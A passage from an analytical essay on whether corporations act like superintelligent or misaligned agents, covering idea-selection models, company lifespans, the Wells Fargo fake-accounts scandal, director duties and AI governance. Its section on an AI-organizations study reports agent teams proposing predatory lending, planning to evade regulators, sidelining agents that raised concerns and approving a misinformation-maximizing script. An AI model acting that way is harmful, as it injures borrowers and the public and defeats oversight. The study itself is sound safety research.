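His most debatable claim is that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, so that firms are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. He offers little evidence for it beyond noting that a company's share price often collapses after it does something stupid. But a share price combines the judgment of many investors, so the collapse shows that one large group can outguess another. A big firm also has so many critics that at least one will have been right about almost any blunder. A person would have to be right regularly, and in advance, to show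 that they are a better strategist than the firm.

### The best of a thousand ideas

Strategy does divide in one way, because a firm can ask everybody for an idea and use the best one. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a simple model of this. He assumes that the quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. For a team of n people whose ideas are independent, the expected quality of the best idea is then

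100 + 20 × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for two people and 2.51 for a hundred.

Miles admits that independence is unrealistic. Colleagues read the same reports and went to similar schools. If their ideas have a correlation of 0.5, half the variance is shared, and picking the best idea gains nothing from that half. The gain over 100 shrinks to the square root of one half, or about 0.71, of what it would be with independent ideas.

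| People | Expected best idea, independent | Expected best idea, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 |

In the video, Miles gives lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand. These fit a standard deviation closer to 10 than to the 20 he states. Either way, each tenfold increase in people adds less than the one before.

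Even in the worst 1 percent of its attempts, a team of a thousand independent people comes up with a best idea that a single person would beat only about once in 200 tries. Miles is happy to call such a team superintelligent. But all of its ideas come from individual humans, so it will never have one that no human could have had. With seven billion people, the expected best idea rises only to about 228.

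The model also depends on somebody recognizing the best idea. Miles's example of how this can fail is move 37 by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be very strong. If an employee of the Go-playing company had suggested it, the managers would almost certainly have turned it down.

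If managers in the model choose the idea that looks best to them, and their ratings correlate at 0.6 with true quality, the gain over 100 shrinks to 60 percent of what it would be with a perfect judge. A hundred independent ideas then yield about 130, slightly less than ten ideas would with a perfect judge. Firms can get around bad judgment by trying ideas out, which is cheap for the wording of an advertisement but very expensive for a rocket.

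### Slow to react

Miles also separates throughput, which is how much work a system finishes in a given time, from latency, which is how long it takes to react. Someone who mails a hard disk can send a huge amount of data per day, but the first bit takes days to arrive. A dial-up connection starts delivering almost at once but transfers data very slowly. Firms are like the mailed hard disk in that they get through far more work than a person could but don't react any faster.

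Even throughput is limited if some of the work has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project can't be divided, 100 people finish it about nine times as fast as one person, and 1,000 people not quite ten times as fast.

Miles thinks firms are controllable largely because they react slowly, so even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. But in his Leipzig talk, Stross gives an example of a government response that came too late. Eight years after Uber started, the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service, but by then it had spread around the world. Courts consist of people too, so a firm doesn't need superhuman reactions to stay ahead of them. If a machine thought much faster than people, it could stay ahead of firms as well.

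### How long companies live

Ito also calls corporations "amortal", a claim that is easier to test. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They found that companies had a half-life of about ten years on the market, regardless of how long they had already traded.

This is close to what "amortal" means. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, while the risk for these companies hardly changed as they aged. But a company with no fixed lifespan can still be short-lived, and many employees outlive the firm that hired them. With a half-life of ten years, three quarters of companies are gone after twenty years, and only about one in a thousand lasts a century.

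But a company that disappears from the data has not necessarily failed. Daepp and colleagues count a "birth" when a company first reports sales in their database and a "death" when it stops. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1 percent of the deaths, bankruptcy 4.5 percent and liquidation 3.5 percent. If only bankruptcies and liquidations counted, and their yearly rate stayed the same, the half-life would be about 125 years. That figure is too high, because some companies sell themselves when they are about to fail, and 28 percent of the deaths have their cause listed only as "other".

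There is also some evidence that companies do age. In *On the Mortality of Companies*, Richmond and Roehner (2022) used American and British data that included start-ups and found that company death rates broadly follow the human pattern, falling after infancy and rising again later in life. Part of the disagreement may come from the age at which companies enter the data, since a company that has reached the stock market has already survived its early years.

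At the other extreme, a few companies last much longer than a constant death rate would allow. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies followed the pattern in their data, none would be likely to reach 200 years, but several in Japan and Europe have. The Japanese company Kongo Gumi was founded in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

Ito was therefore roughly right about "amortal", at least for listed companies, but that is little evidence for or against "super-intelligence". A short life doesn't mean a firm is stupid, because the rivals that buy it or drive it out of business are usually firms too.

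### What nobody directs

Hillis makes the best case for the claim. He contributed to *Possible Minds* (2019), the book that came out of Brockman's discussions of Wiener, and gave a talk on the same theme. In *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) says that corporations and nation states are much more powerful than people in some ways and much weaker in others. For example, a corporation can follow the details of bills going through Congress as no individual can.

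Hillis adds that nobody directs everything a corporation does. In his account, no one at Facebook decided to encourage groups of conspiracy theorists. That grew out of the way the company made money. Software has also taken away some of the freedom employees used to have. A clerk could once ignore a senseless or unkind policy, but now the policy may be part of the program, and the clerk can't help even if he wants to.

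These are good observations that a list of what firms can do at Go or chess would leave out. Hillis's explanation is weaker. He relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, which he takes to mean that a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls, so no individual could control a corporation. But people usually want to control only a few of a firm's effects, and they need only enough responses to deal with those. A judge can close a factory without knowing what is in the storeroom. Being hard to control is also not a sign of intelligence, since traffic jams are hard to control too.

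In the discussion after the talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that even a community of foragers might be a superintelligence compared with one of its members. By Hillis's standard it probably would be. Nearly any group that cooperates would then qualify, and the term would not distinguish corporations from other such groups.

Another defense counts a firm's computers as part of the firm. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, uses it against Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI risk. Muehlhauser had said that the brains in an organization are limited to the size of skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The post replies that many organizations already have warehouses full of computers. It also argues that only the skills an organization needs to achieve its goals should count,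 so it doesn't matter if an oil company can't compose music. By that standard a pocket calculator would also be superintelligent, because it has every skill it needs. The point about warehouses was reasonable at the time and is much stronger now.

### Firms that run on AI

For his comparison, Miles deliberately assumed that firms didn't use AI, because otherwise the problem would become recursive. He chose StarCraft as one of his examples because it was a strategy game that humans still won. Both assumptions are now out of date. In January 2019 DeepMind showed its program AlphaStar beating professional StarCraft players, and a company that wants to win at Go today can run a program.

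AI loosens several of the limits on firms. Software can react faster than any employee. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct even if no manager understands it, so a person no longer has to recognize a good idea as good. Large jobs also take less time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

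None of this supports Ito's remark, which was about corporations as they were in 2017. If a firm becomes superhuman by running superhuman AI, it is an example of what people are worried about, so it can't also be a familiar precedent for it.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define artificial superintelligence by comparison with large organizations. To qualify, a system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and be perhaps ten times faster. They describe such a group as roughly the size of a large corporation or a whole research field. As with Bostrom's definition, an ordinary firm can't qualify, because it is what the system has to beat.

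They also treat organizations as a model for how AI might become superintelligent. They define AGI as a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Many AGI agents could form larger agents, "such as fully automated corporations", and solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Such a firm could have the properties that Yudkowsky found missing in human corporations. Its members could think faster than people and improve their own code. The firm could also make as many copies of its best worker, memories included, as its computers could run. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

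It is less clear how much cleverer such a firm would become as it grew. Genewein and colleagues think that human groups gain from working in parallel and from members' different specialties. Today's teams of AI agents often gain only from working in parallel, because their specialization tends to be superficial. The researchers say it is an open question how much a group of near-identical models can add to the knowledge of a single one.

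Miles's model gives a reason for doubt, because copies of the same AI will tend to have similar ideas. If those ideas have a correlation of 0.9, the expected best of 100 is about 116, slightly worse than for three people with independent ideas, and the expected best of 1,000 is only about 120. An automated corporation could do an enormous amount of work in a day, but it would need better or more varied models to have much better ideas.

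## Whether corporations pursue narrow measures at others' expense: a bank, the law and teams of AI agents

Ito could be right that firms pursue narrow measures at other people's expense even if firms aren't superintelligent. The danger comes from proxy measures, which are numbers that stand in for a goal but that people can raise without serving it. One of the best-documented examples is at the American bank Wells Fargo.

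### Eight products per customer

Wells Fargo wanted every customer to have eight of its products, such as checking accounts, credit cards and home equity loans. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, told shareholders in 2010 that the number was eight because it "rhymed with great", according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing. Public Citizen's *The “King of Cross-Sell” and the Race to Eight* (2016) recounts that the bank had reported 3.7 products per customer in 2000. House Financial Services Committee Republicans later put the average at almost six.

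The measure made some sense, since a customer who buys a lot from one bank probably trusts it. But an employee can also raise the number by opening an account the customer doesn't want or know about.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes how managers pushed sales up. The heads of the retail division set goals they expected only half the regions to meet and ranked employees against one another. They raised the daily targets every January, and bankers held back new accounts from December so that they would count in January. In Los Angeles, district managers put on costumes and had each manager run past them to a whiteboard to report the sales figures.

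Thousands of the bank's employees cheated, and its own analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card accounts that customers may not have authorized, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million*. The Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* adds that employees forged signatures and changed customers' contact details, partly so that nobody could reach those customers for satisfaction surveys. Stumpf had taken comfort from good survey results, but the cheating had distorted the surveys that might have exposed it.

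The same thing happened to the bank's measure of quality, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. It fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012. The real decline was probably larger, because employees also moved customers' money into the fake accounts to make them look active.

This fits Ito's argument well, because a count of products had displaced the customers' needs that the bank said it started from. His explanation, that money crowds out every other value, fits less well. The CFPB expected refunds of at least $2.5 million, a little over a dollar per suspect account, while the bank paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020. A bank that cared only about its long-run profit would have stopped. The division's leaders did worry about money, since they feared stricter standards would hurt their results, but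 they were protecting their division's figures at the expense of the whole bank. Ito's comparison with cancer describes this better than his remarks about money do.

Ito's comparison also leaves out the authorities who eventually stopped the cheating, though they were slow. The division's top managers knew about it by 2002, and in 2004 an internal investigator called it a "growing plague". The directors write that nobody identified it to the board as a noteworthy risk until 2014. But the *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review* by the OCC, the federal regulator that supervised the bank, found that the board had received regular reports since 2005 showing that sales violations were the largest source of internal ethics complaints. The regulator's version is more believable here because the directors were judging themselves. It also reflects badly on the regulator's own examiners,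 who had the same reports from 2010 and did not look for the root cause.

Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 employees between 2011 and early 2016 without solving the problem. After 2013, when the sales goals began to rise more slowly, allegations fell, and by 2016 customers were putting money into more than 95 percent of new accounts. The bank had also started to watch its employees more closely, so the change in goals may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the improvement fits Meadows's ranking, in which changing a system's goals does more than enforcing its rules. The bank announced the end of its sales goals in September 2016, five days after it settled with the authorities.

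In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, went further and forbade Wells Fargo to grow beyond $1.95 trillion in assets (Schroeder and Anand, 2025, *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*). Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) calls the punishment unprecedented. The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after the bank had improved its governance and risk management (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of the enforcement action the following March (Federal Reserve, 2026). Ito wrote that healthy cells limit their own growth. Wells Fargo didn't, but a regulator could limit the bank's growth from outside without understanding everything that went on in it.

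### What the law asks of directors

If the law forced directors to put profit above everything else, reforms like these would be hard to keep up. Benjamin Kuipers looked into this before Ito wrote. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), he argues that corporations are artificial agents that already share the world with people. He relies on a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. He counts corporations as intelligent because they also have goals and make plans to reach them.

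This requires much less than superintelligence. Kuipers thinks that corporations have no imagination of their own and no conscience, and he considers the risk from the Singularity very small. He argues that a large firm is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, citing Apple's removal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. But a chess club can expel its founder too, so the example shows only that the firm doesn't belong to one person.

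His discussion of the law is more useful. People who think directors must maximize profit usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 case in which Michigan's Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". The court said directors could choose how to pursue that goal but couldn't replace it with another. In 2010 a Delaware court applied similar reasoning to the founders of Craigslist, who had protected their company's culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay.

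Kuipers counters this with the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors act in the corporation's best interests, and anyone who sues them has to prove otherwise. The presumption is weaker when somebody tries to buy the company. In *Unocal* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court required directors who resist a takeover to show that it is a threat and that their response is reasonable, but let them consider the effects on customers, employees and the community. In *Revlon* (1986), it held that once a sale is inevitable, the directors' job is to get the highest price.

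Kuipers concludes that directors of an ongoing company may weigh interests other than profit if they can justify it on the grounds of long-term value to shareholders. For example, a company with a lot of coastal property could spend money on fighting climate change. On this reading, no law required Wells Fargo to keep its sales goals, and its directors could have dropped them years earlier.

But Kuipers's conclusion also partly supports Ito. Directors may care about a coastline as long as they can express its worth as shareholder value, which is close to what Ito means by a master currency. This requirement is very loose in practice, because it is hard to prove that treating people well won't benefit shareholders in thirty years. The law therefore seems to restrict the reasons directors give more than what they do.

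The people who work for a firm also have their own purposes. On Arbital, Yudkowsky notes that an executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal legal trouble. If a firm had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would take the greatest legal risks without getting all of the benefit. Yudkowsky accepts that some firms, such as tobacco companies, have behaved like psychopaths toward outsiders, but he doubts that many would act against the personal interests of everyone in them.

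At Wells Fargo, these divided loyalties led to both resistance and fraud. Some senior regional leaders objected to the sales goals, and the board later credited them for it. But a banker afraid of losing a job could open a fake account that did the bank no good, and the head of the division kept the number of dismissals from the board. If everyone had been perfectly loyal to the bank, there might have been less fraud, but there would also have been less resistance if the bank as a whole had pursued a terrible goal.

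### An AI consultancy and a bank's loans

AI agents offer a way to study organizations whose members all start out with the same values. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents on 12 tasks with AI organizations, which are teams of AI agents with different roles that communicate and work toward one goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results come from its model Claude Opus 4.1.

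In ten of the tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client who wanted to cut costs or make more money. The researchers based each of these on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so every client had a problem that a real firm had allegedly solved by breaking the law. In the other two tasks, the AI wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

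One client was a regional bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. In their blog post about the experiment, Shen and colleagues report scores on scales from 0 to 1:

| | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| AI organization | 0.8 | 0.35 |

The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers, on the grounds that this would be predatory lending, and suggested programs to improve customers' financial health. The organization proposed to find customers in low-income zip codes and give them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. It also planned to keep regulators from looking too closely.

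This task was based on the real case of the mortgage lender Countrywide Financial. In December 2011, the Justice Department announced a $335 million settlement over claims that Countrywide had charged more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers higher fees or put them into subprime loans. The blog post gives the correct amount, but the paper gives $355 million. Both call the money a fine, though the Justice Department describes it as relief for the victims.

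Across the consulting tasks, the organizations scored on average 2.92 points lower than single agents on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, so refusals could explain part of the gap. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. When the client wanted to sell more painkillers, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and organizations 3.42.

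Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. Managers had split each task into parts, and an agent that was only searching the web or projecting revenue rarely considered what the whole plan would do to people. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them. In one of the software runs, an agent wrote a script that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced system itself but approved the script anyway.

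Wells Fargo had similar trouble. Its lawyers, auditors and personnel staff mostly dealt with complaints one at a time, so few of them saw the pattern. The head of the retail division disliked hearing from people who did.

Because every agent ran on the same model, the difference must have come from putting them in a team. This supports Wiener's view that organization matters more than whether a machine is made of metal or of flesh and blood, but two other results complicate it. The researchers tried 90 different consultancies, with 3 to 16 agents and various chains of command, and the structure made little difference. The choice of model mattered much more, so better members can evidently make a better organization, though not always. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consulting tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. It nearly vanished in the sepsis task too,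 but stayed at 0.14 in the news task.

AI models graded the consulting proposals and might have rewarded careful wording, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. The human raters also preferred the single agents, by 0.72 to 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than the AI grader's 0.85 to 0.42. OpenAI's models showed a gap in only some of the tasks. The researchers also chose tasks that reward wrongdoing, so the results don't show how often a team would do wrong in ordinary work. No human firm took part, so nobody knows whether a human consultancy would have compared any better with a single human consultant.

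### An AI company that asks for limits

AI companies involve both of Ito's subjects, because they are corporations under pressure to grow and they build the machines he thought people had too much faith in. Anthropic has tried to change what such a corporation is accountable for. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Its directors therefore don't need to show that every precaution benefits shareholders in the long term.

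Anthropic's share structure goes further. When the company filed to go public in October 2026, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described two special shares that carry votes but no right to profits. A trust holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold the other through a company, and it carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The public can buy ordinary shares, but their votes would decide little unless the founders disagreed among themselves.

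This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster growth, but not from other sources of pressure. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the company has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. It will need enormous revenue to pay for them, whoever has the votes. Founder control doesn't guarantee restraint either. Mark Zuckerberg controls Facebook's parent company in much the same way, and Hillis used Facebook as an example of a company that did harm nobody had decided to do.

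Some leaders in the industry have also supported outside limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes compulsory risk assessments and outside testing for the leading AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they let a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. In an earlier essay, in September, he had argued for slowing AI development and offered a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to it, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

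Proposals like these raise suspicions of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf wants regulation, but not from the head of a company that is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares.

The suspicion of regulatory capture is plausible, because a rich company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a new rival can. But a government that could block risky training could also block Anthropic's, and a company that only wanted to keep rivals out would have little reason to ask for that power. Amodei also agrees with Karpf that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, a warning reported by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

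Ito complained that people in Silicon Valley heard almost nothing that contradicted their faith in growth. That is no longer true of the AI companies, whose own leaders warn about what they are building. It is harder to tell whether the companies have also learned restraint. Amodei's rules would bind competitors too, and a company would have good reason to insist on that whether it sincerely wanted to slow down and feared it might fall behind or wanted to protect its lead. Giving up a large amount of growth before any law required it would be better evidence of restraint, but the $417 billion in leases suggests that Anthropic is planning to grow a great deal.

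If the companies don't restrain themselves, governments will have to do it, and they may have much less time than they had with Wells Fargo. The bank ended its sales goals about 14 years after managers first learned of the cheating. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. The usual remedies may also work less well. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might fail with AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Wells Fargo's investigators could interview the people involved, and its board could take back $28 million of Stumpf's pay, but an AI agent's account of its own reasons may be wrong, and it has no pay to take back.
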